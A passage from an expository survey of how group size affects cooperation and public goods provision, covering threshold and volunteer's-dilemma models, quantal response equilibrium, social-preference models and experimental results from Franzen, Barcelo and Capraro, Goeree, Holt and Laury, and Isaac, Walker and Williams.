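As a group grows, a model can hold fixed either the number of contributors required or the number of members who can shirk, but these are two extremes. A petition in a city probably needs more signatures than one in a village, but perhaps not the same share of the population. Battaglini and Palfrey let the required number, m, grow at any rate with group size. Members of their groups have different, privately known costs of contributing, which can be arbitrarily close to zero and for some members exceed the benefit.

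They find that if the required number of contributors, m, grows more slowly than n^(2/3), where n is the group size, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of success approaches 100% as the group grows. If m grows faster than n^(2/3), nobody contributes once the group passes a certain size. For the first result to hold when a group becomes eight times as large, for instance, the required number has to become less than four times as large. Equivalently, the required fraction, m/n, must fall faster than the cube root of 1/n.

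The exponent comes from comparing the last contributor's cost with the chance of being pivotal. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

1. To have m contributors on average, everyone with a cost up to m/n must contribute, so the last of them pays m/n.
2. That person gains the benefit v only when pivotal. If m people contribute on average, the actual number usually misses m by something like √m, so the chance of hitting any particular number is at most about 0.4/√m.
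3. The last contributor is willing to pay only if m/n is below 0.4v/√m, which means that m must be below (0.4vn)^(2/3).

With a benefit of 0.8, this approximation allows about 47 contributors in a group of 1,000 and about 4,700 in a group of a million. The larger group can mobilise a hundred times as many people, but they make up less than 0.5% of its members.

Large groups therefore fail if the required number of contributors is a constant share of the group, however small. If a fifth of the members must contribute and the benefit is 0.8, ten people succeed about 68% of the time, while in a group of 80 nobody contributes. If the required number is constant, private costs reverse the earlier result, and very large groups almost always succeed, whereas the success rate for Nöldeke and Peña's identical members ends up at 53%. Both results are correct, and they differ because Battaglini and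 Palfrey's large groups include many people for whom contributing is nearly free, while a group of identical people has none.

Success is guaranteed only in the best equilibrium. If the good needs more than one contributor, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

### What communication changes

Members who can talk before they decide can avoid some of the waste. Battaglini and Palfrey give the example of a community event that needs three organisers from a group of ten and is worth 0.5 to each member. Costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the ten cannot communicate, there is no equilibrium in which anyone contributes, so the event never takes place.

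Now suppose they use a sign-up sheet. If fewer than three people sign, the organisers call the event off and nobody does any work. If more than three sign, a draw picks three of them. Battaglini and Palfrey call this a volunteer-based organisation. Those picked are willing to do the work because they know the event would fail without them. Signing up is less risky than contributing without knowing how many others will, because nobody works for a failed event or does more work than is needed. In this example, Battaglini and Palfrey's condition implies that each person signs with a probability of about 26%, and the event takes place about half the time.

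The group could succeed every time if it drew three of its ten members at random and forced them to contribute. Even someone with a cost of 1 would accept this arrangement in advance, since a 30% chance of being picked makes the expected cost 0.3, which is less than the certain benefit of 0.5. But anyone who is then picked and has a cost above 0.5 would rather not contribute. Without coercion, the group has to rely on people whose costs are below the benefit, and some of them will not contribute because they hope that three others will.

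Communication can help a lot in groups of realistic size. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, the benefit is 0.8 and a group of n people needs 0.2 × n^0.85 contributors, or about 18 out of 200 and 500 out of 10,000. Without communication, nobody contributes in groups of 200 or more. With a sign-up scheme, even a group of 10,000 succeeds more than 20% of the time.

However, this advantage disappears as the group grows without limit. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that no voluntary scheme changes the dividing line at n^(2/3). If the required number of contributors grows faster than that, the chance of success still goes to zero, though much more slowly. They conclude that extremely large societies need taxes or some other form of compulsion to provide such goods. This conclusion does not apply if the benefit is at least as large as anyone's cost. Everyone picked in a draw would then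 comply willingly, so the only remaining problem is deciding who should act, which communication solves.

People can also coordinate by watching what others do, although the game is then no longer one-shot. In Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, people can join in any of a series of periods and see how many have already joined. If one volunteer is enough, somebody eventually volunteers as long as at least one person's cost is below the benefit, and larger groups wait less. If the good needs several people, a slow start can make those who haven't joined suspect that most of the others have high costs, and people may stop joining for good before the group reaches the required number. Very large groups either succeed almost immediately or not at all, and the dividing line is again the cube root of 1/n.

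## Models with errors and concern for others

The models so far assume that people care only about their own payoff and always choose the option that maximizes it. Such people contribute nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or linear public goods game, but real people do contribute. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) gave each of 32 students 25 tokens and had them make ten one-shot decisions without learning the others' choices. Students received 5 cents for each token they kept and only 2 or 4 cents for each token they contributed, so contributing nothing always paid them the most. Average contributions nevertheless ranged from 4.9 to 14.5 tokens across the ten decisions.

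The students may have contributed by mistake or because they cared about the others. Models of errors and models of concern for others can both explain contributions above zero, but they predict different effects of increasing group size.

### Equilibrium with errors

In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose better options more often but sometimes err, and they expect others to do the same. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995. In the most common version, called logit, a person contributes with probability

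p = 1/(1 + e^(−λD)),

where D is the expected payoff from contributing minus the expected payoff from not contributing. The number λ is the precision. At λ = 0 people might as well toss a coin, and as λ rises their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. D usually depends on how often the others contribute, and in equilibrium they contribute with the same probability p.

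Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, point out that an "error" can represent either a miscalculation or a motive that researchers cannot observe, such as a sense of duty that varies in strength between people.

Errors alone do not create a group-size effect in the prisoner's dilemma. A contributor loses c whatever the others do, so D = −c and the contribution rate is 1/(1 + e^(λc)) for any group size. The same holds in a linear public goods game with a fixed marginal per-capita return m, where each unit contributed costs the giver 1 − m. If m falls as the group grows, mistaken contributions cost more and contributions drop, as they did in Isaac and Walker's experiments.

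### Errors in the volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, the cost of a mistake does depend on the size of the group. Bland, in *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, uses a version in which volunteering costs 0.2 and each member receives 1 if somebody volunteers and 0.2 if nobody does. The good is therefore worth 0.8 and volunteering costs a quarter of that, the same ratio as in the earlier table for Diekmann's model. Here

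D = 0.8 × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.2.

Bland estimated a precision of about 11 from the choices in an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. The next table compares the resulting equilibrium with the one without errors.

| Group size | Volunteer rate, no errors | Volunteer rate, with errors | Chance of no volunteer, no errors | Chance of no volunteer, with errors |
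|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 18.9% | 10.9% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21.0% | 8.9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22.0% | 7.2% |

In a group of three, volunteering and not volunteering have the same expected payoff when everyone volunteers half the time. People with no reason to prefer either option choose each half the time anyway, so errors don't change the rate of volunteering. In larger groups, the rate without errors is below 50%, and errors raise it. With errors, the chance that nobody volunteers still rises slightly between groups of two and three, then falls. In a group of 12, it is only a third of what it would be without errors.

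The volunteer rate never drops below about 10%, because someone who is certain that another person will act loses only 0.2 by volunteering, and at this precision people make a mistake of that size about one time in ten. In a group of a hundred such people, someone would almost always volunteer. Errors also raise the expected payoff in larger groups, from 0.80 to 0.90 in a group of 12, but they lower it slightly in a pair, to 0.78.

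Goeree and Holt proved that the chance of no volunteer approaches zero in very large groups for any amount of error, and that it falls with every added member if errors are large enough. When errors are small, it can rise before it falls. At a precision of 50, it climbs from 8% in a pair to 18% in a group of 12, then drops slowly to 15% in a group of 100 and 10% in a group of 1,000.

The proof relies on errors having no upper limit, so that there is always some chance that a person volunteers even when doing so clearly leaves them worse off. If errors could never shift a person's comparison of the two options by more than 0.1, a very large group would still fail 12.5% of the time. Battaglini and Palfrey's result for private costs depends on the lowest cost in the same way, because an error that makes volunteering more attractive is mathematically the same as a lower private cost.

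### Thresholds and elections

Goeree and Holt apply the same equation to threshold games. In their example, contributing costs 1 and the good is worth 6 to each member, so D is 6 times the chance of being pivotal, minus 1. Solving the equation at a precision of 1 for several group sizes gives the following results.

| Group size | Contribution rate, 3 required | Provision probability, 3 required | Contribution rate, 8 required | Provision probability, 8 required |
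|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 88% | 27% | below 0.1% |
| 15 | 35% | 94% | 55% | 64% |
| 20 | 31% | 97% | 46% | 77% |
| 30 | 28% | 99.5% | 36% | 89% |

If the good requires three contributors, people contribute less often in larger groups, but if it requires eight, the contribution rate is highest in a group of intermediate size. A group of ten is so unlikely to have eight contributors that nearly all contributions are errors. A group of fifteen has a realistic chance, and the contribution rate is twice as high. The rate falls again in still larger groups because each person is less likely to be pivotal.

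Provision improves with group size in both cases, whereas it gets worse in Nöldeke and Peña's model without errors. This difference depends on frequent errors. At a precision of 1, people who know their contribution will be wasted still make it 27% of the time.

An election resembles a threshold game in which the other side's turnout sets the threshold. In Goeree and Holt's version, two sides of equal size compete, the side with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. A vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie. With six voters on each side, a victory worth 2.5 and a voting cost of 1, the game without errors has two symmetric equilibria, with turnouts of 5% and 95%. In a laboratory version of this game, turnout settled between 20% and 30%. At a precision of 2.5, turnout in the equilibrium with errors is about 28%. As the two sides grow, the chance that one vote affects the result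 approaches zero, and turnout falls towards 8%, the rate at which people make a mistake that costs 1.

Goeree and Holt chose the precision to match turnout in that experiment. They also used a lower precision for the early rounds, when turnout was higher. The match is therefore weak evidence for the model.

### What the model with errors rules out

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of choices in any single game if researchers may choose the distribution of errors freely. Without further restrictions, the model's fit to those choices therefore does not explain them.

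Errors that average zero can lead people to choose the worse option most of the time, even when only one person is choosing. Suppose someone chooses between payoffs of 1 and 2, and errors add 2 to the value of the worse option nine times out of ten and subtract 18 the tenth time. These errors average zero, but the person picks the worse option 90% of the time. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a general version of this example and excludes such cases with a few conditions. The most important are that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and that they choose an option more often when its payoff rises.

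The logit formula meets these conditions, and it does rule out some results. In the volunteer's dilemma, the predicted rate of volunteering always lies between 50% and the rate without errors. With Bland's payoffs, the model predicts that each member of a group of three volunteers half the time, whatever the precision. For a group of six, the predicted rate can be anywhere from 24% to 50%, depending on the precision, so a good fit at that size alone would be weak evidence for the model.

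A stricter test keeps the precision fixed while group size changes. Haile and colleagues regard such comparisons as the most promising way to test the model, but note that researchers often estimate a new precision for each version of a game instead. Bland's estimate passes this kind of test more convincingly because a single precision has to account for five group sizes. The model describes individuals less well. Goeree, Holt and Smith found that people differed more in how often they volunteered than a model with identical players allows.

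Predictions about group size can also depend on the formula used to model errors. Bayer, Dong and Wu (2018), in *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*, studied firms that compete on price. Adding sellers can raise the average price under the logit formula but lowers it under another common formula, in which choice probabilities depend on a power of the payoffs.

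In linear public goods games, the model with errors alone fails a simpler test. Contributing less always earns a person more, so people who only make errors should give less than half their tokens on average. But in two of the ten decisions in Goeree, Holt and Laury's experiment, students gave more than half.

### Warm glow and altruism

Warm glow and altruism lead to different predictions about the effect of group size. Warm glow, the satisfaction of giving, does not depend on how many people benefit, whereas altruists care about what the others receive.

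The simplest model of altruism adds up the payoffs of all the others, multiplied by a weight w, and adds the result to the person's own payoff. It is equivalent to the one-parameter version of a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin that Barcelo and Capraro use, in which utility is

U = a × (own payoff) + (1 − a) × (sum of everyone's payoffs).

The sum includes the person's own payoff, so w = 1 − a. In the public goods game, a unit costs the giver 1 − m and brings the others m(n − 1) in total. An altruist gives if

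w ≥ (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)).

With m = 0.5, an altruist contributes if the weight w they place on others' gains is at least 1/3 in a group of four but only 1/39 in a group of 40, so larger groups should give more. In Barcelo and Capraro's prisoner's dilemma, contributing costs c and the others' total gain is always b, so the condition is w ≥ c/b and group size has no effect.

The students' choices fit altruism better than warm glow. Goeree, Holt and Laury compared groups of two and four in four cases where the benefit to each other member stayed the same. Contributions were 2.6 to 4.0 tokens higher in the larger group in three cases, and 1.8 lower in the fourth. The estimated altruism weight was 0.10, so a typical student would give up at most 10 cents for someone else to receive a dollar. Once the model included altruism, warm glow added nothing significant.

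Splitting a fixed benefit among more people reduced giving, which simple altruism does not predict. Students gave an average of 7.7 tokens when each token brought 6 cents to one other person, but 4.9 when it brought 2 cents to each of three others. Contributions also fell in two similar comparisons, from 11.7 to 10.7 and from 14.5 to 10.6. Goeree, Holt and Laury matched this pattern better with a model in which an extra cent for the others matters less when those others already have more in total.

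### Dislike of inequality

People may also care about how their payoff compares with those of others. In Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, a person's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where xᵢ is the person's own payoff and the sums run over the other members. The parameter α measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. β is at least 0 and no greater than α.

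Barcelo and Capraro ask whether such a person would contribute if everyone else did. In the public goods game with an endowment of 1, a lone free rider gains 1 − m and ends up 1 ahead of every other member, whatever the group size. The person therefore contributes if β ≥ 1 − m, and group size has no effect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone free rider saves c and ends up c + b/(n − 1) ahead of each of the others. The person contributes if

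β ≥ c/(c + b/(n − 1)).

When contributing costs 10 cents and produces a benefit of 30 cents, a free rider in a pair finishes 40 cents ahead of the partner, and β must be at least 0.25 for someone to contribute instead. In a group of eleven, the gap is only 13 cents, and β must be at least 0.77. Free riding creates less inequality in a larger group, so more people are willing to do it.

These predictions hold even if some of the others do not contribute. If a share s of the others free ride, the person contributes when β(1 − s) − αs is at least the cost of contributing divided by the gap between a contributor and a free rider. In the public goods game, only the expected share of free riders matters, not their number, and in the prisoner's dilemma the condition still becomes harder to meet as the gap shrinks.

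Goeree, Holt and Laury also fitted this model to their data and estimated α at −0.22. The negative value suggests that their students liked others to earn more than they themselves did. Dislike of inequality may matter more when people bargain over how to divide something.

### Combining total welfare and the worst-off

The fuller version of Charness and Rabin's model gives weight both to total payoffs and to the payoff of the worst-off member:

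V = (1 − α) × (own payoff) + α × [δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (sum of payoffs)].

Here α is the weight on other people's interests as a whole and δ is the part of it that goes to the worst-off. If everyone else contributes, a further contribution changes V by

- −(1 − α)(1 − m) + α[δm + (1 − δ)(mn − 1)] in the public goods game, per unit given
- −(1 − α)c + α[δb/(n − 1) + (1 − δ)(b − c)] in the prisoner's dilemma.

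The first expression rises with n because the group's total gain grows. The second falls because each of the others, including the worst-off, gets a smaller share of the benefit. With m = 0.5, a person with α = 0.3 and δ = 0.5 gives nothing in a public goods group of four but everything in a group of 40. In the prisoner's dilemma, with b = 30 and c = 10, the same person contributes in a pair but not in a group of eleven.

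Barcelo and Capraro leave open how fast the benefit of contributing would have to grow for group size to make no difference. For this person, the total benefit would have to rise from 30 cents in a pair to about 55 cents in a group of eleven, but never above 60 cents in a group of any size.

### Capraro's cooperative equilibrium

Valerio Capraro proposed a model with no parameters to estimate, and Barcelo and Capraro extended it from pairs to larger groups. In this model, people imagine that everyone intends to do what is best for the group and forecast what they would earn given that some may back out. They then cooperate just enough to secure that amount.

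1. Another member would gain c by backing out alone, but could lose b − c if the others backed out too. The model sets the chance that this member backs out at the gain divided by the gain plus the loss, which is c/b.
2. The chance that none of the others backs out is (1 − c/b)ⁿ⁻¹. In that case a cooperator earns b − c. Otherwise the cooperator assumes the worst, a payoff of −c.
3. The forecast is therefore b(1 − c/b)ⁿ⁻¹ − c. People cooperate with the probability that gives everyone this payoff on average, or not at all if the forecast is negative.

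The predicted cooperation rate is

[b(1 − c/b)ⁿ⁻¹ − c]/(b − c), or zero if this is negative.

With b = 30 and c = 10, it is 50% in a pair, 17% in a group of three and zero in any larger group.

In the public goods game, the chance that another member backs out is (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)), which falls as the group grows because each person has more to lose. If r is the chance that none of the others backs out, the predicted share of the endowment is

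[m + m(n − 1)r − 1]/(mn − 1), or zero if this is negative.

With m = 0.5, people give nothing in a group of four, 26% in a group of ten and 35% in a group of 40.

The model correctly predicts the direction of both effects but not their size. Barcelo and Capraro observed a lower cooperation rate in groups of eleven (26%) than in pairs (41%), but higher contributions in groups of 40 (69%) than in groups of four (39%). They suggest adding errors to the model.

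It also applies only to "highly symmetric" games, which have a single Nash equilibrium and a single best outcome for the group, and in which everyone acts the same way in both. The volunteer's dilemma is not highly symmetric because it has several equilibria.

The following table shows how a larger group affects contributions in each model, for a public goods game with a fixed marginal per-capita return and a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed total benefit.

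| Model | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest without errors | None (always zero) | None (always zero) |
| Self-interest with logit errors | None | None |
| Warm glow | None | None |
| Altruism, or one-parameter Charness–Rabin | Positive | None |
| Fehr–Schmidt | None | Negative |
| Two-parameter Charness–Rabin | Positive | Negative |
| Cooperative equilibrium | Positive | Negative |

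## One-shot experiments with prisoner's dilemmas and public goods

Models that allow for errors or concern for others differ in whether they predict that people contribute more or less as a group grows. Few experiments have tested this with people who decide only once, but the opening rounds of repeated games provide some further evidence.

### Franzen's four games

Franzen compared a prisoner's dilemma, a chicken game, a volunteer's dilemma and an assurance game. He expected group size to have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game, and he found none. In the volunteer's dilemma and the assurance game, people cooperated less often in larger groups.

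The predicted effect of group size in a chicken game depends on how the game is extended to more players. In the two-person version described earlier, each player contributes half the time in equilibrium. If payoffs in a larger version depend in the same way on the share of the others who contribute, the equilibrium rate stays at one half. The volunteer's dilemma is also a kind of many-person chicken game, but one contributor is enough at any group size, so the equilibrium rate falls as the group grows.

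In an assurance game that needs everyone's contribution, trusting the others becomes harder as the group grows. If each of the others independently has a 90% chance of contributing, a player's contribution succeeds 90% of the time in a pair but only 35% of the time in a group of eleven.

Holt's *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* gives Franzen's figures for a volunteer's dilemma in which the good was worth 100 to each member and volunteering cost 50. The next table compares them with the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

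| Group size | Share who volunteered | Share in equilibrium | Chance of no volunteer at the observed share | Chance of no volunteer in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 50% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 29% | 7% | 35% |
| 5 | 43% | 16% | 6% | 42% |
| 7 | 25% | 11% | 13% | 45% |
| 9 | 35% | 8% | 2% | 46% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% | below 0.1% | 48% |
| 51 | 20% | 1% | below 0.1% | 49% |
| 101 | 35% | 0.7% | below 0.1% | 50% |

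People volunteered about half as often in groups of seven or more as in pairs, but still far more often than in equilibrium. Even at a rate of 20%, a group of 51 people is almost certain to include at least one volunteer. The contribution rate therefore fell with group size, while the probability that the good was provided rose.

In pairs, 65% of people volunteered, and in groups of three, 58% did. Errors alone do not explain these rates, because the logit model never predicts a rate above 50% with these payoffs. Some volunteers may have wanted to help, although a small sample could also exceed 50% by chance.

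Franzen gave each participant a group size and a set of payoffs and asked for a single choice, according to Oshima (大島) in *繰り返しボランティア・ジレンマ・ゲームの実験的検討*, an experimental study of the repeated volunteer's dilemma. Because the participants did not play in actual groups, the chances of no volunteer in the table are calculated from the individual rates. The money was also hypothetical, according to *Let George Do It*, an experimental paper on helping. Volunteering therefore cost participants no real money, which could have raised the rates at every group size.

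The volunteer rates in the table also suggest how precise the experiment was. They were 25% in groups of seven, 35% in groups of nine, 20% in groups of 51 and 35% in groups of 101. Theory doesn't predict such jumps, so they are probably due to chance. If the prisoner's dilemma data were equally noisy, the experiment could easily have missed a real fall of 10 or 15 percentage points. Franzen's finding of no effect is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

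### Two online experiments with real money

Barcelo and Capraro recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants received 30 cents for taking part and another 10 cents to keep or give away. They first had to answer four questions, including which choice would earn them the most and which would earn the others the most. Anyone who answered any of them wrong could not continue, so the people who contributed had shown they knew it would cost them money.

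In the public goods game, participants could contribute any part of their 10 cents, and each group member received half a cent for every cent contributed.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 66 |
| Gave nothing | 48% | 21% |
| Gave all 10 cents | 31% | 61% |
| Average gift | 3.9 cents | 6.9 cents |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0002, 95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 4.5 cents). About a fifth of participants gave part of their money at each group size, so the change came mostly from more people giving everything and fewer giving nothing.

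The larger group also had more money at stake. If everyone gave everything, each member of a group of four would finish with 20 cents, and a lone free rider with 25 cents. In a group of 40, these amounts would be $2.00 and $2.05. A free rider gains 5 cents in both cases, but 5 cents may seem hardly worth taking when everyone could have $2. The experiment cannot separate this effect from a wish to help more people.

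In the prisoner's dilemma, each participant either kept 10 cents or gave it all away, which created 30 cents for the others to share. In pairs, 31 of 75 people (41%) cooperated, compared with 20 of 78 (26%) in groups of eleven. Each person's payoff was the same at both group sizes if everyone cooperated (30 cents), if nobody did (10 cents), if only that person kept the money (40 cents) and if only that person gave it away (0 cents).

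This result (P = 0.04) is much less secure than the one for public goods. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 31 percentage points. If one more person in the groups of eleven had cooperated, the P value would have been about 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05. If the true rates are 41% and 26%, another experiment of the same size would find a significant difference only a little more than half the time. An 80% chance of finding it would require about 140 people at each group size.

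Barcelo and Capraro also tested only two group sizes, pairs and groups of eleven. Pairs may be a special case, because all the benefit goes to one person and there is only one other person to trust. Barcelo and Capraro cite a repeated experiment by Jelena Grujić and colleagues (2012) that kept the cost and the total benefit fixed. In that experiment, pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five did not differ significantly. A comparison of pairs with groups of eleven cannot show whether cooperation keeps falling in groups larger than three.

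In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger group had a lower contribution rate but more total contributions. At the observed rates, a pair has 0.8 cooperators on average and a group of eleven has 2.8. But because each contribution creates 30 cents at either size, people earn less on average in the larger group, about 15 cents each compared with 18 cents in a pair. In the public goods game, average earnings rise from about 14 cents in a group of four to $1.41 in a group of 40. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of people giving. Even if the average gift had stayed at 3.9 cents, members of the larger group would have earned about 84 cents each.

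### Why the prisoner's dilemma results differ

Franzen found no effect of group size in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas Barcelo and Capraro found a negative one. These results may not conflict. With 25 people at each of two group sizes, an experimenter would detect a difference like Barcelo and Capraro's only about one time in five. Barcelo and Capraro's data are also compatible with a true difference of a few percentage points.

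Real money is another possible reason. Franzen's participants lost nothing by saying they would cooperate, whereas cooperators in Barcelo and Capraro's experiment gave up 10 cents, a third of their fee for taking part. Someone who gives away real money may care more about whether the others will do the same, which depends on how many others there are.

The payoffs in the two games may also have changed differently as the group grew. Barcelo and Capraro kept the total benefit of a contribution fixed in their prisoner's dilemma. If a contribution instead brings a fixed amount to every member, as in their public goods game, altruism would counteract any tendency to cooperate less in a larger group, and the two effects could cancel out.

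Barcelo and Capraro also point out that two earlier one-shot studies each changed either the cost or the benefit of cooperating along with the number of people. Dawes and colleagues (1977) found no effect of group size, and Komorita and Lapworth (1982) found a negative one.

Experiments with repeated play support the idea that the total benefit matters. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, review prisoner's dilemmas in which the cost of cooperating and the total benefit stayed the same as group size changed. Marwell and Schmitt (1972) found less cooperation among three people than between two, and Bonacich and colleagues (1976) found that it fell across groups of three, six and nine, which suggests that the decline continues beyond three people. When Bonacich and colleagues had the total benefit increase with group size, larger groups cooperated more.

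### Varying the cost and the benefit separately

In an ordinary public goods game, raising the marginal per-capita return both reduces the giver's net cost of contributing and increases what the others receive. Goeree and colleagues separated these effects in the ten one-shot decisions described earlier. When a student gave away a token worth 5 cents, the amount returned to the giver could differ from the amount each other member received.

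The next table shows the average contributions, in tokens out of 25, for the groups of two and four compared earlier. Within each row, only group size changes.

| Returned to the giver per token | Received by each other member | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 2 cents | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 4 cents | 4 cents | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 cents | 6 cents | 11.7 | 14.3 |
| 2 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 | 10.5 |

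All three increases are statistically significant. The one decrease, in the second row, is the only case that matches an ordinary public goods game, with a marginal per-capita return of 0.8. It doesn't show that larger groups give less in ordinary games, because Nosenzo and colleagues tested the difference separately for the students from each of the two universities and found it insignificant both times. The averages in that row also look odd beside the neighbouring ones, since pairs gave slightly more when the other person received 4 cents than when the other person received 6. This suggests that chance moved some averages by a token or so.

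Lowering the cost of giving increased contributions more, on average, than doubling the group size. When the amount returned to the giver rose from 2 cents to 4, the cost of giving a token fell from 3 cents to 1, and students gave between 3.8 and 5.8 more tokens.

As the previous section noted, the same students gave less when more people shared a fixed total benefit, so the experiment produced both of Barcelo and Capraro's findings in one set of people. This makes it less likely that the difference between their two studies came from how they presented the games or from who took part.

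However, the students saw all ten decisions on one sheet, and they revised 57 of their 320 choices before handing in the sheet. Comparing versions side by side may have made them more sensitive to the payoffs than people who see only one version. In the one-shot experiments from the University of Innsbruck mentioned earlier, cooperation hardly changed with the ratio of costs to benefits.

Goeree and colleagues later asked 12 more students to make similar decisions in groups of two, four and twelve. Students gave more when more people benefited, but the rise from four to twelve members was smaller than a simple altruism model predicts. Goeree and colleagues' alternative model, in which extra money for the others matters less and less, predicted the averages well. This suggests that the effect of group size weakens as the group grows, though a sample of 12 students is too small to establish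 how large the effect is.

### First decisions in repeated games

In most public goods experiments, the same people play about ten rounds and see the results after each. Their first decision is the closest to a one-shot choice because they have not yet seen what the others do. It still differs slightly, since someone who expects nine more rounds may give to encourage the others.

Nosenzo and colleagues ran ten rounds with 364 students, who each received 20 tokens per round. They used marginal per-capita returns of 0.3 and 0.75, but tested groups of two and three only at 0.75, because at 0.3 a contribution in a group that small would cost the giver more than it brought the whole group.

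| Return | Group size | Given in first round | Given on average over ten rounds | Given in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 40% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 52% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 77% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 71% | 55% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 74% | 65% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 77% | 49% | 19% |

At the low return, larger groups gave more from the first round (P = 0.04). At the high return, group size made no difference to the first decision, but contributions then fell faster in larger groups, and over ten rounds pairs gave significantly more than groups of eight. The ten-round averages at the high return therefore hide the fact that people in small and large groups started out giving the same.

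One explanation for the faster decline is that many people cooperate only as long as everyone else does, so a single free rider can make the rest stop. If one person in five is a free rider, a cooperator has a 20% chance of meeting one in a pair and a 79% chance of meeting at least one in a group of eight. People can react this way only after seeing what the others did, so in a one-shot game free riders can discourage cooperation only if people expect them.

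Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that group size had little room to raise contributions when the return was high, because people already gave about three quarters of their tokens. In Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game, groups of four gave only 39%, so larger groups had plenty of room to give more.

### Groups of 40 and 100

Groups of eight or ten are small compared with the groups that Olson thought would fail. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) reported 87 experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of up to 100. They could not fit such large groups into a laboratory or afford to pay all the students. In 77 of the experiments, students logged on to a computer network whenever they chose, had several days for each round, and earned up to three extra points towards their course grade.

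The percentages below, which Nosenzo and colleagues calculated from the original data, are averages over ten rounds.

| Group size | Given at a return of 0.30 | Given at a return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 40% | 38% |

At the lower return, people in groups of 40 and 100 gave about twice as much as people in groups of four. At the higher return, group size had no significant effect. The return strongly affected contributions in groups of four but had almost no effect in groups of 40 or more, where people gave about 40% at either return.

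Some of the increase at the lower return may reflect how many students logged on. If a student missed a round, the computer recorded a contribution of zero. In the later rounds, up to 60% of students in groups of four at the lower return missed their turn, compared with 35–45% in groups of 100. Missing a turn may be a form of free riding, but it may also mean that a student had forgotten or lost interest.

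Other experiments show that absence is not the whole explanation. Isaac and colleagues ran three single-sitting sessions with groups of 40 playing for cash, and these groups gave even more than those playing for course credit. In Isaac and Walker's earlier single-sitting cash experiments, groups of ten gave 29% at the lower return, while groups of four gave 13%.

Large groups gave little when the return was low enough. When each member received 0.03 tokens for every token given, contributions in groups of 40 fell steeply over the rounds, to the low levels of the small groups. A token given in these groups was worth 1.2 tokens to the group as a whole, the same as in a group of four at a return of 0.30.

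*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, a working paper from a project by Joachim Weimann and colleagues, covers laboratory experiments with groups of up to 100. Nosenzo and colleagues list results from the same project at even lower returns. At a return of 0.02, groups of 60 gave 11% and groups of 100 gave 13%. At 0.04, they gave 20% and 23%. Doubling the return therefore raised contributions by 9 or 10 percentage points, while adding 40 people raised them by only 2 or 3.

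### Why the effect depends on the return

Larger groups give more than smaller ones when returns are low but not when they are high, and altruism can explain this pattern. As the previous section showed, the lowest weight on others' gains at which an altruist contributes is (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)). Isaac and colleagues derived the same expression as the number of tokens that each of the others must give, on average, for someone who gives one token to end up no worse off than if nobody gave. They expected people to give more when this number is low.

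When each unit contributed returns 0.30 units to every member, giving is worthwhile in a group of four only for someone who values each other member's payoff at least 0.78 times as much as their own. In a group of 100, this threshold falls to 0.02. With a return of 0.75, the threshold is only 0.11 even in a group of four, so most people who care about the others at all have enough reason to give.

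Estimates of altruism show how much this could matter. Goeree and colleagues estimated a separate altruism weight for each of their 32 students. Six of the estimates were negative, and the highest was 0.45. The table below shows what share of the students would be altruistic enough to contribute in each of Isaac and colleagues' games, with a weight of zero for the three students who never gave anything.

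| Group size | Altruistic enough at a return of 0.30 | Altruistic enough at a return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 63% |
| 10 | 25% | 72% |
| 40 | 69% | 72% |
| 100 | 72% | 72% |

The calculated pattern resembles the contributions that Isaac and colleagues observed: group size makes a big difference at the lower return until the group reaches about 40, and little difference at the higher return. The calculated and observed levels differ, partly because contributions fell over the ten rounds and partly because people make errors. Those errors explain why even groups of four at the lower return gave something. For Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game, the same calculation gives 16% in groups of four and 72% in groups of 40, compared with the 31% and 61% who gave everything in their experiment.

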